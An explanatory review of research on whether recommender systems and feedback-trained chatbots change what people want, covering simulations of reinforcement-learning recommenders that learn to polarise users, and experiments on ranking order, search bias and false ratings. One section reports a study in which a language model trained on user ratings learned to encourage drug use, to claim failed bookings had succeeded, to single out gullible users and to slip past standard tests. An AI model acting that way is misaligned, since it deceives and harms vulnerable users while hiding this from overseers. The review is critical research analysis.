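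Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, propose a test for whether a recommender exploits its ability to change users' tastes. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time. In a recommender, the reward usually comes from engagement. A recommendation can raise later rewards by giving the system a better record of the user's tastes, or by changing the tastes themselves. Kasirzadeh and Evans call exploiting the second route user tampering. Their test compares the system with one trained in the same way in a world where recommendations don't affect users' preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things, the system engages in user tampering.

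In the original example, a long-horizon recommender trained in that other world would show A, since B would stay at 0.5. The actual recommender shows B, so it is tampering. When B starts at 0.65, the myopic recommender would show B in either world, so by this test it isn't tampering, even though the user's tastes still change. The test precisely distinguishes incentivised influence from accidental influence.

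### Simulated recommenders that learn to steer

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a learning system would find such a strategy by itself. Their simulated recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It trained on five users. The "strong left" user, for example, clicked on left-wing articles 40% of the time and on the others 10%. Kasirzadeh and Evans also built in a rule, loosely based on studies of social media, that seeing the opposing side's articles made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's.

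They used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. With left-wing users, the trained system used roughly the first quarter of the session to infer their preferences. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on, and in the second half it recommended left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whose tastes it couldn't shift, it mostly recommended centrist articles. It used the same strategies with users who were not part of its training.

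Showing right-wing articles to the strong left user could increase total clicks. Each one brings about 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing article would. But if seven or eight of them raised the chance of a left-wing click from 40% to the simulation's ceiling of 75%, the last fifteen recommendations would bring 11.25 expected clicks instead of 6.

A much cruder recommender did about as well. It chose at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had earned the most clicks per showing. Kasirzadeh and Evans are worried because repeated training kept producing the polarising strategy even though a safer one earned similar rewards. But the similar rewards also mean that a designer who ruled out the polarising strategy would have earned only slightly less reward in this simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably,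 but only the simulated users' probabilities of clicking change.

A system may learn to exploit delayed effects even when its designers mean it to be myopic. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study changes that an algorithm causes in its own future data, and what might reveal a hidden incentive to cause them. For example, a news recommender could become more accurate by making its users easier to predict. The incentive is hidden if the system behaves as though it were absent.

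One of their tests is a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point in the next round. A program that always defects earns −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. A myopic program should still defect, because it ignores the next round.

Programs trained in the ordinary way did defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies their settings. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Each program still learned only from its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate had higher scores when copies were made. A form of Q-learning set to ignore future rewards also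 kept cooperating in three of five runs, without population-based training.

This somewhat supports Ammann's point that a company can have a long horizon even if its ranking model doesn't. A firm that repeatedly tests several myopic rankings and keeps the most successful does something similar to population-based training. Whether this process selects for changes in users depends partly on whether the same users stay with the same ranking.

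Krueger and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simulated news recommender. Showing an article in the top position always made the type of user who saw it more interested in similar articles. Users also became more or less loyal to the service depending on how much they liked the top article. With population-based training, the recommender reached high accuracy sooner, and its users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and one type usually dominated within a few hundred steps. This change in the mix could make a service's audience look more extreme even if no individual had changed, because other users had left.

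Krueger and colleagues built their news simulation so that every recommender changes its users. The experiment tests only whether population-based training produces more change than ordinary training. It did so only once the recommender's accuracy passed 60%, and below that level it was associated with smaller shifts. One proposed remedy is to move each program between separate groups of users so that it can't benefit from its earlier influence. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

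### Predicting and penalising shifts in preferences

If a company could predict how a new recommender would change its users, it could reject the worst designs before launch. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to make this prediction from ordinary logs of what users saw and chose. They train a neural network to infer preferences that would explain each user's next choice, given everything the user saw and chose before. They then use the network to simulate the user. The new recommender offers a list, the network predicts a choice, and both are added to the history for the next round. Repeating these steps gives an estimate of the user's eventual preferences.

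Carroll and colleagues judge whether a predicted shift is worrying by comparing it with shifts they treat as safe. One safe baseline is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is a "natural" shift, which they would ideally define as how the user's preferences would develop if they could see and take in all available content. Nobody can observe that, so they instead use the preferences the user would develop if a recommender chose content at random.

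They take the items a user chose under the new recommender and ask how much the user would have valued them with the safe preferences instead. The penalty is the difference:

penalty = sum over all items of (value under the user's new preferences − value under the safe preferences)

They tested the method on simulated users who tended to drift towards preferences that the feed made easy to satisfy. These users also chose less randomly when they held certain preferences, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them towards those preferences. The penalised systems were trained on an equally weighted sum of current engagement and the two safe-baseline scores. The table gives the average totals for sessions of ten choices.

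| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but with items that had a slightly negative value under its users' original preferences. The myopic one pushed users in the same direction, though less far. Penalising the long-horizon recommender brought its users' preferences much closer to both baselines. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, to a little below the level of the ordinary myopic system, though Carroll and colleagues describe the reduction as slight.

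Those figures come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. Doing the same with real people would mean experimenting on them. The method also worked when the recommender trained on the neural network's imitation of users. The network's estimates ranked the systems in the right order but were less accurate about the size of a shift. Judged by natural preferences, the unpenalised long-horizon system scored −1.09, but the network's estimate was 2.05. A company relying on that estimate would have thought its system far more benign than it was.

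The effect of the penalty depends on the baseline. In the example with A and B, if the baseline is the user's initial preferences, showing B twice scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 instead of 1.4. Showing A twice still scores 1.2, so the system chooses A and no longer has an incentive to change the user. But if B had started at 0.65, showing it twice would score 1.3, and the system would still choose B. This penalty doesn't stop a system from giving people what they already prefer, even when doing so strengthens the preference.

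With the natural baseline, a random recommender would have shown B as the first item half the time, so the user's expected probability of clicking on B by the second item is 0.7. Showing B twice then scores 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, the same as showing A twice. With three items, showing only B scores 2.0 and showing only A scores 1.8. The random feed would probably have given this user a taste for B eventually, so the penalty treats most of the change as natural.

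Ashton and Franklin approve of penalising the wrong kind of shift but object to defining the right kind by reference to a random feed, because this ignores whether users welcome the change. A recommender that helped a user who wanted to like mushrooms to do so would be penalised. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will sometimes penalise harmless recommenders. Another proposed remedy is to reward a system according to a separate model of the user's tastes, so that it gains nothing by changing the real ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if such a model stayed fixed, someone who became interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the recommender would keep getting too little political news.

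### More clicks on less-liked items

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) ask in *Understanding or Manipulation* whether more clicks mean that a recommender understands its users better. They first show each simulated user every item by itself and record the probability of a click. The items with the highest probabilities are the user's favourites. Then they let a recommender arrange items in lists, and measure the click rate and the share of clicks that go to favourites. If the click rate rises while the favourites' share falls, they call the result manipulation.

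In one experiment, simulated users choose between forms of transport that differ in travel time and price. Their favourite is fast but expensive. A second option is slow but cheap, and a third, the decoy, is slightly slower and more expensive than the second. The users dislike regretting a choice, so seeing the decoy makes the second option look better to them. They are also less likely to look at items further down the list.

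The two lists contained the same three options. Moving the slow option and its decoy to the top raised the click rate from 0.2559 to 0.2642, a gain of about 3%, while the favourite's share of clicks fell from 0.4992 to 0.2415.

In a comparison list with an in-between option in place of the decoy, rearranging the items left the click rate unchanged at 0.2663, but the favourite's share still fell from 0.4508 to 0.2140. So most of the favourite's loss seems to come from its lower position, while the decoy accounts for the extra clicks.

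Zhu and colleagues then trained two kinds of ranking model on clicks from such lists. One scored each item separately, and the other accounted for how the items in a list affected each other. When all the training data came from lists that exploited the decoy, the second model got more clicks, but a smaller share of those clicks went to favourites. It had learned to use the decoy from the data alone.

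The transport experiment concerns choices within a single list, and the users' underlying tastes stay the same. Zhu and colleagues also simulated repeated recommendations and measured how much each user's list of favourites changed between rounds. Models that used people's recent behaviour caused larger changes. Only these simulations are about induced preference shifts, although they use the word "manipulation" for both the simulations and the transport experiment.

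### What simulations leave open

These simulations support the claim that a recommender can learn to change its users' tastes if exposure can change them in a way that makes people easier to please or predict, and if the system's training takes later clicks into account. They can't establish that real tastes behave this way. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising rule themselves, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would benefit from changing preferences. Carroll and colleagues' neural network learns how preferences change instead of relying on a hand-written rule, but it was trained on simulated users. Applying the method to real logs would still require an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and nobody could check its estimates against people's true preferences.

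Researchers outside the companies have little data for testing these models. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders proprietary, and that even with clear evidence of a shift in users, people would still disagree about whether it was harmful. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) uses Amazon book ratings to examine whether the company's recommender has made it harder over time for readers to change their preferences. The ratings are only a biased fraction of the data the recommender uses, and the study does not claim to have found conclusive evidence.

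Outsiders also can't easily tell how far ahead deployed systems plan. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that major platforms such as Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning in their recommenders. They cite two papers by Facebook researchers, one from 2018 on Horizon, the company's platform for applied reinforcement learning, and one from 2020 on controlling how often the company delivers products to users. Carroll and colleagues describe optimising for long-term engagement as a growing trend, and credit work led by YouTube, Meta and others with significant gains in real use. These reports are reasonable evidence that large companies had applied reinforcement learning to recommendation by 2022, but they don't show which feeds depend on it in 2026, or whether any of those feeds has learned to change its users' tastes.

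Knowing that a system uses reinforcement learning is also not enough to tell whether changing a user would increase its reward. Such systems usually multiply each later reward by a discount factor, γ, for every step of delay. In the example with A and B, showing B twice is worth 0.5 + 0.9γ, and showing A twice is worth 0.6 + 0.6γ. B wins only if γ is more than one third. A company could therefore use reinforcement learning with a discount factor so low that changing this user would not increase the total discounted reward. To assess the risk, outsiders would need to know the discount factor, what counts as a reward, and how long the system follows each user.

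Most research assumes that any manipulation is a side effect of pursuing another goal. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) raises the possibility that a company or individual could deliberately use such a system to steer people for money or political advantage. Hiding or removing the system's own incentives would not protect against this.

### Language models trained on user feedback

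The same incentive can arise in chatbots. Companies usually train language models on ratings from paid annotators, but users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free and reflect what customers like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model trains on such ratings. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards answers with good ratings and away from those with bad ratings.

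In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist to people who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. In another, it tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. A third setting involved people who were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, and a fourth involved political questions.

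Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The model encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with political views, however extreme. With undecided users, it left out the risks and greatly increased the proportion who went ahead. Training also increased problematic behaviour in models from Google's Gemma 2 family, including one with 27 billion parameters.

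Most real people would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding this. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on it, and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. We should expect this from training on ratings, since treating the two groups differently gets more approval than treating them alike. Average satisfaction, or a spot check of ordinary conversations, could therefore look excellent while the system was harming its most vulnerable users.

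The attempted remedies only partly worked. In the therapy setting, adding examples from two existing safety datasets made little difference, even when they were up to three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the therapy model scored no differently on them than it had before training.

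These experiments provide more evidence about exploiting people's existing weaknesses than about changing what they want. The simulated drug user already wanted drugs, and the traveller couldn't see that the booking had failed. The undecided users come closest to an induced preference shift, because the chatbot influenced what they did and a good experience afterwards raised their ratings. But Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic, and they measured an action rather than a lasting change in taste.

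Williams and colleagues did not test real users, which they argue would be costly and perhaps unethical. They cite a user study by Wen and colleagues (2024), which found that training on human ratings can lead models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues also tried optimising over up to ten steps instead of one or two, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve, but their experiments don't show this.

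## Experiments on the order of items

A simulated user responds to a ranking however its programmer decided. Real people are harder to study, but researchers can fairly easily test one part of the argument against recommenders, which is whether order alone affects what people choose. They can show everyone the same items, randomize the order for each person and compare the choices. Any difference caused by the same item appearing in a different place is a position effect.

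### Why the top item stays on top

Researchers who study clicks often use an examination model, which splits a click into two steps. The person has to look at that place in the list, and what they find there has to appeal to them:

probability of a click = probability that the person examines the position × probability that the item appeals

Suppose everyone looks at the first item in a list but only 40% of people reach the fifth. Items A and B each appeal to 20% of the people who look at them, and the system happens to put A first and B fifth. Out of 1,000 visitors, all look at A and 200 click on it, while 400 look at B and 80 click on it. A gets two and a half times as many clicks as B, even though the two are equally good.

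A ranker that learns from these clicks without correcting for position will estimate that A appeals to 20% of people and B to 8%. So it keeps A first, the next 1,000 visitors produce the same counts, and the new data seem to confirm the estimate. Even a better item can get stuck below A this way. If B appealed to 30% of the people who looked at it, it would get 120 clicks and still rank below A. In fifth place, it would have to appeal to more than half of the people who looked at it to overtake A.

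The correction is easy if the company knows how many people examine each position. Dividing B's 120 clicks by the 400 people who looked gives the correct click rate, 30%. To find out how many people look, the company can show the same item in random positions. If A gets 200 clicks in first place and 80 in fifth, people examine the fifth position 40% as often as the first.

The model is a simplification, since an item's neighbours can also affect its appeal, as the decoy did in Zhu and colleagues' transport simulation. But it usefully predicts that moving an item changes whether people look at it but not what they think of it once they have. If so, a feed's order controls people's attention without directly changing their tastes.

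### Hotels in random order

Position effects are hard to measure on a working site because good rankers put good items first. The top hotel in a list may get its bookings because of its position, or because of its price and view. The travel site Expedia separated these effects in an experiment that showed some users its usual ranking and others hotels in random order. Ursu (2016) analysed the results, which cover 166,036 searches over eight months, in *The Power of Rankings*.

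In the random lists, people were more likely to click on a hotel if it was near the top. But once they had clicked, its position made no difference to whether they booked it, as the examination model predicts. In Expedia's own ranking, position also appeared to affect bookings after a click. An analyst with only the logs from that ranking might have concluded that a high position makes people like a hotel more, when Expedia had put the better matches there.

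Ursu also wanted to know why people click less on hotels lower in the list. People might expect those hotels to be worse, or they might not want the effort of going further down. To find out, she looked at cases where Expedia had inserted an advertisement for an unnamed hotel at a discount, which pushed the hotels below it down the list for reasons unrelated to their quality. People clicked less on a hotel when one of these advertisements had pushed it down, so Ursu concluded that effort explains the effect.

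Her model expresses that effort in dollars. The dissertation puts the average position effect at $2.64, and the published article, Ursu (2018), revises this to $1.92. Earlier studies without random rankings had produced estimates as high as $35, so the true effect on hotel shoppers seems much smaller than some of those studies suggested.

The order of a list can also help the people who use it. In the dissertation, Ursu estimated that ranking hotels by how well they suited shoppers would almost double the shoppers' welfare, an average gain of $28.69. At least 40% of that gain would come from searching less. Expedia's revenue would also rise by up to 4.59%. These figures come from her model rather than a trial, but they illustrate why a position effect is not evidence of manipulation.

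The hotel result might not carry over to social media feeds. People have good reason to inspect a hotel before spending a few hundred dollars on it, but they look at each post in a feed for only a moment.

### Posts on Reddit and Bluesky

Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Ranking Effect* with posts from Reddit, a site of topic-based forums. They took screenshots of its feed of popular posts and rotated the ten posts in each one, so that a given post appeared first for some participants, second for others, and so on. Rotating the posts rather than shuffling them kept almost every post next to the same neighbours. The 585 participants, all American Reddit users, each saw three sets of posts and had two minutes per set to pick one to three posts they would like to read more about. They then rated six of the ten on whether each felt relevant to them, seemed misleading and looked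 well made.

Moving a post from the top to ranks 6–10 cut the odds that a participant would pick it by about 40%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the chance itself fell by a little less. In the raw counts, participants picked the top post 36% of the time and each of the lower five 23% of the time on average, a fall of about a third.

The effect of position is large compared with that of people's own interests. Moving a post from the lower half of the list to the top raised the odds by roughly 67%. The odds were 40% higher when a post matched a topic the participant had listed as an interest, and about 110% higher when it came from a forum they said they visited. The researchers controlled only position, though, so the figures for interests are correlations.

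When asked how they had chosen, 94% of participants mentioned the content of the posts and 4.6% mentioned position. They rated the same post about as relevant, trustworthy and well made at the bottom of the list as at the top, so the examination model's prediction held for posts as well as hotels. However, participants spent only about 13 minutes on the whole study, so it can't rule out a slower effect of position on what they like.

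Position effects may be stronger in live feeds than in screenshots. In *Paper Skygest*, Greenwood and Garg (2026) describe a feed they built for the social network Bluesky. It shows people posts about academic papers from accounts they follow, and about a thousand people use it each day. Users were four times as likely to like a post that appeared first as one that had never appeared higher than fifth. In the Reddit experiment, participants picked the first post only about 1.3 times as often as the fifth.

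One likely reason is that the Reddit participants were told to choose from a short list, while a Bluesky user can read one post and leave. But Greenwood and Garg did not randomise the order, so some of the fourfold difference may not be due to position. Their feed puts the newest posts first, so no algorithm had picked the top post for its appeal. Someone might still open the feed because a friend has just posted about a new paper, and then like that post. Greenwood and Garg acknowledge that only a randomised trial could rule out this kind of explanation.

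They also cite a study of an email that lists new economics papers in an order its senders regard as random. The paper at the top got 33% more views and 27% more citations. A small advantage in attention can evidently have consequences for years, at least for the paper's authors, even if no reader's taste in economics changes.

### Rearranged search results

Outsiders usually can't change the order in which a large platform shows items, but they can rearrange them on a volunteer's screen. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) wrote a browser extension that reordered search results from Google and Bing. Each time a participant searched, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, picked an arrangement at random and displayed it. Some arrangements left the results unchanged, while others swapped two of the top three or hid advertisements and shopping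 boxes. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms.

Over five months, 85 people supplied 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google. Google's top result got 43% of clicks in its normal place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place, a 44% drop. When moved down two places, it lost more than half its clicks. In every arrangement, the result shown first got the most clicks on average. Google's ranking still carried some information about quality, because its top result did better in first place than its second or third result did there.

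These numbers give a lower bound on performative power, the largest average change in participants' data that a firm can cause. Each search counts as 1 if the person clicks on Google's original top result and 0 otherwise. Swapping the first two results lowers the average from 0.43 to 0.24, so Google's performative power over these clicks is at least 0.19. Swapping the first and third raises the bound to 0.27.

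The true figure may be higher, both because Google could make other changes and because individual changes can cancel out in an average. Suppose 100 people search, and the swap stops 25 of them from clicking on the result but prompts 6 others to click on it. The click rate falls by 19 percentage points, but performative power counts all 31 people whose behavior changed.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had in mind a 2017 case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service. Google had pushed rival services down the results and put its own in a prominent box. The extension could imitate both steps by comparing pages that had boxes and advertisements with pages where it had hidden them. On searches where Google normally showed a shopping box, the combination of lower placement, boxes and advertisements reduced clicks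 on the top result by 66%. Such searches made up only 3.2% of the data, so this figure is less certain than the main one.

The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted directly, and other groups might click differently. However, the Commission's decision reported a similar effect in the United Kingdom for a drop of two places, which makes the main result more credible. These clicks could shift without any change in what people wanted, since someone looking for a cheap kettle may end up buying the same kettle from a different shop.

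### Search order and voting intentions

The next experiments measured opinions as well as clicks. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015), Epstein and Robertson reported five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants used a search engine to read about candidates, and the researchers varied which candidate the top-ranked pages favoured. Biased rankings shifted undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, and much more in some demographic groups. The researchers could also disguise the bias so that participants showed no awareness of it.

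This result is compatible with the Reddit experiment, in which order did not change people's judgements, because the two experiments measured different things. Chan and colleagues asked what people thought of a post, while Epstein and Robertson asked what they thought of a candidate after reading whichever pages they had opened. If pages attacking one candidate fill the top of the list, people will read more attacks on that candidate, which can change their opinions even if order has no effect on how they judge any single page.

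A later experiment supports this explanation. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022) repeats the original design with 208 people, who were the comparison group in a study of answer boxes. On average they searched for about four minutes and opened about four results. The proportion voting for the favoured candidate shifted by 44.1%. Yet their average impression of that candidate fell slightly, from 7.10 to 6.90, while their impression of the other candidate fell much further, from 7.07 to 4.42. Ratings of trust followed the same pattern. The search seems to have given people reasons to reject one candidate rather than made them enthusiastic about the other.

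The same group has found the effect repeatedly. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) replicated it in three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries and tested ways to suppress it. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) extended the design to artificial intelligence, fracking and the origins of homosexuality, with 1,137 Americans. Epstein co-wrote both papers, so neither is an independent check. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025), the thirteenth study in the series, refers to several other full or partial replications and reports shifts of between 20% and 80% among undecided voters.

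It is much less clear how far these results apply to real elections. The American participants in the 2015 experiments chose between candidates from an Australian election, and most would have known very little about them. A few web pages can easily change an opinion that someone formed five minutes earlier from a short summary. The fifth experiment was more realistic, because it recruited voters in India during the 2014 national election, but it too included only undecided voters. Epstein and Li likewise screened out anyone with strong opinions. In a real campaign, people also hear from friends, television and the candidates. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (2025) argues instead that repeated exposure to similarly biased content produces increasingly large shifts. That is plausible if the exposures are all biased in the same direction, but they often won't be.

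The results may also depend on habits that people have formed with search engines. *The Multiple Platforms Effect* attributes the size of the shift to learned trust in top results. Most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the top result is usually right, so people go on trusting top results even when a question has no single correct answer. People don't learn this trust from social feeds, and Chan and colleagues found no extra trust in top posts, so the voting figures should not be applied directly to feeds.

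Even where the effect is real, people may have changed their votes without changing their values, for example because they read that a candidate was dishonest. This would still matter a great deal for an election, especially if what they read was misleading.

### Popularity rankings and political news

Most of these experiments fixed the order in advance. On a real platform, people's clicks help set the order that later users see. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) studied this feedback loop, first with a model and then with people, in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*.

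Their model resembles the examination model. Each user sees ten articles about the same event, from outlets ranging from far left to far right. The chance that a user clicks on an article depends on the attention its position gets multiplied by how much its political stance appeals to that user. Each click adds one point to the article's popularity, and more popular articles move up. The platform can change these rules by giving an article a large bonus when a user likes or shares it. It can also build separate rankings for left, centre and right, so that each group's clicks affect only its own list.

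To put realistic numbers into the model, the researchers showed randomly ordered articles to 432 people. Moving an article up one place in the list multiplied its chance of a click by about 1.09, so the first article got roughly 1.4 times the attention of the fifth. People preferred outlets that shared their politics. Those at the political extremes were more likely to say they would like or share what they had clicked on, at nearly 50%, compared with 30–40% for moderates and centrists.

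That last difference gives people with extreme views more influence over the ranking. Suppose a click earns one point and a like or share adds a bonus of 100. A click from someone who likes or shares half the time then adds 51 points on average, compared with 36 for someone who does so 35% of the time.

In simulations with 250 artificial users, larger bonuses and more separation between the lists both led to more extreme reading and widened the gap between what the left and the right read. Separating the lists had the stronger effect. The evidence for these separate effects comes only from the model.

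The experiment with people compared only two platforms, one with a single list and no bonus, and one with fully separate lists and the 100-point bonus. D'Ignazi and colleagues recruited 1,534 people and ran three independent rankings for each platform on each of four topics, with about 250 participants in each ranking. On the second platform, clicks on extreme articles from a person's own side rose by about 20% among both left-wing and right-wing participants, mostly replacing clicks on centrist news. Centrists' choices did not change significantly.

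This happened because people clicked on articles near the top, which kept them there. On the shared list, centrist articles had an average rank of 2.4 and far-right ones 7.7. On the right's separate list, far-right articles rose to 3.2 and centrist ones fell to 5.5.

The rise in extreme reading was not statistically significant for climate change, and the gap between left and right did not grow for gender policy. Three rankings per condition are too few for a test that treats each ranking as one observation, so the reported significance depends on counting clicks, or blocks of clicks, within the same ranking as separate observations. The 100-point bonus is also a deliberately extreme setting. Still, the model's predictions matched the experiment closely, which is good evidence that the loop works as described, at least in this artificial setting.

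Each participant saw only one list per topic, so no one had time to develop a new taste. The second platform's audience still became more extreme in its reading, because similar people arrived one after another and found different articles at the top. Someone looking at the platform's logs could easily mistake this for radicalisation. D'Ignazi and colleagues note that they measured what people read, not what people believed.

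None of these experiments later offered people a neutral menu to see whether their preferences had changed. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had to assume that rearranging one search did not affect how people behaved in the next. The experiments show that whoever sets the order has considerable control over what people notice and choose while that order is in place, but not whether the order changes what people want afterwards.

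## Experiments on whether recommendations change what people like

A feed's order can determine which songs or programmes people try, but we can't infer much from that about whether they enjoy them more. To test whether recommendations change enjoyment, researchers can keep an item the same, randomly vary what a recommender predicts about it, and then ask people how much they like it.

In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues asked people to re-rate films they had already rated. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues summarise the results in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011). When people saw no prediction, they gave much the same ratings as before. Sometimes the screen showed a "predicted" rating that was really the person's earlier rating raised or lowered by one point, so someone who had given a film three stars might see a prediction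 of four. People then tended to move their ratings in the same direction.

The participants had all watched the films before the experiment, so the false predictions can't have changed how much they enjoyed the films at the time. The predictions may have changed their memories, or only the ratings they entered.

### A sitcom with a false rating

Adomavicius and colleagues wanted ratings from people who had just seen something for the first time, so they showed 206 people the same episode of a little-known sitcom, about 24 minutes long. Each person then rated it from one to five stars, in half-star steps. Six groups of about 30 read that a recommender system predicted they would give the episode either 1.5 or 4.5 stars. The researchers had made up both numbers and assigned them at random. A control group of 29 saw no prediction.

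The experiment also varied when people saw the prediction and how much reason they had to trust it. Some saw it before the episode and others only afterwards, just before giving their own rating. Among those who saw it beforehand, half read that it came from "our recommender system", and the other half read that the system was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative.

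In a second study, the researchers raised or lowered the predictions that a working recommender had made for each person. A third study used jokes and gave each participant predictions that were wrong by varying amounts.

People's ratings moved towards the false predictions. The journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013), reports that the effect was linear, so a prediction that is two stars too high shifts a rating about twice as much as one that is one star too high. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so Adomavicius and colleagues rejected the idea that it came purely from the number itself, or from priming, in which a low prediction might, for example, make viewers more alert to weak jokes.

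When predicted ratings influence the ratings people enter, they distort the data companies use to train and check their systems. Suppose someone would give a programme three stars without seeing a prediction, but the system shows them a prediction of four. If predictions move ratings 30% of the way towards the predicted value, the person enters 3.3 stars. The company records an error of 0.7 stars instead of 1, so its system looks more accurate than it is. It also adds the inflated rating to the person's profile, where it affects predictions for similar programmes.

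The 2011 version concludes that viewers' preferences are malleable, while the 2013 version says that their "preference ratings" are. The later wording is better supported, because a viewer who enters four stars instead of three has changed a rating but might be no more likely to watch the next episode.

### Paying more for a song

A price is a more demanding measure than a star rating because people have a reason not to exaggerate what they would pay. The same researchers ran three experiments on digital songs for *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* (2018). In the first, they gave songs random ratings of one to five stars and asked participants what they would pay for them. Participants believed the ratings were predictions based on their own past preferences.

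Each extra star raised the amount people would pay for a song by an average of 12–17%, according to the researchers' account, republished by The Lowdown Blog (2018). A summary from the University of Minnesota's Carlson School, where two of the researchers worked, gives 10–15%. With a 12–17% increase, someone who would pay 60 cents for a song would pay about 67 to 70 cents if it had one more star.

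The participants could play samples of the songs, but after hearing a sample, people may not be sure they will still like the song after ten plays. If a system with data on your taste gives the song five stars, it is reasonable to offer a little more for it, as you might after a friend recommends it. The stars were meaningless, so the participants were misled, and a shop could profit by inflating its ratings in the same way. But the offers measure how much people expected to enjoy the songs, which may differ from how much they later enjoyed them. A researcher could test whether the false stars made people like the songs more by offering to buy the songs back a month later. If they did, people would ask higher prices for the songs that had been shown with more stars.

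### Hits in the Music Lab

Besides showing predictions, a website can suggest that something is good by showing how many people have already chosen it. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up Music Lab, a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. Over two experiments, it attracted 14,341 participants, most of them under 25.

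Salganik and colleagues showed one group only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided these people at random among eight "worlds". Each world had its own download counts, starting from zero, so each song had eight separate chances to become a hit.

Showing download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less so. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and approaches 1 if a single song gets them all. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, a later reanalysis by Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), gives figures showing that the counts raised the coefficient from 0.25 to 0.35 in the first experiment and from 0.20 to 0.51 in the second. The second experiment also listed songs in order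 of downloads, so its larger increase was partly due to the songs' positions in the list.

Success also became harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song in between could rank almost anywhere, depending on the world. Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar results with a second pool of participants, who differed from the first in demographics, behaviour and preferences.

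These results concern downloads, but Music Lab also collected ratings. Visitors who clicked on a song had to rate it from one star ("I hate it") to five ("I love it") while it played, and then decided whether to download it. In their supplementary material, Salganik and colleagues use the ratings mainly to check that downloads are a sensible measure of success. In the first experiment, songs with higher average ratings had higher download rates among people who played them, with a correlation of 0.87.

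If the counts made people like popular songs more, we might expect visitors who saw the counts to download a larger share of the songs they played. We can check this roughly using the totals in the supplement.

| Experiment | Download counts | Listens | Downloads | Downloads per 100 listens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Hidden | 5,394 | 1,578 | 29.3 |
| First | Shown | 21,971 | 6,626 | 30.2 |
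| Second | Hidden | 5,643 | 2,192 | 38.8 |
| Second | Shown | 20,217 | 8,106 | 40.1 |

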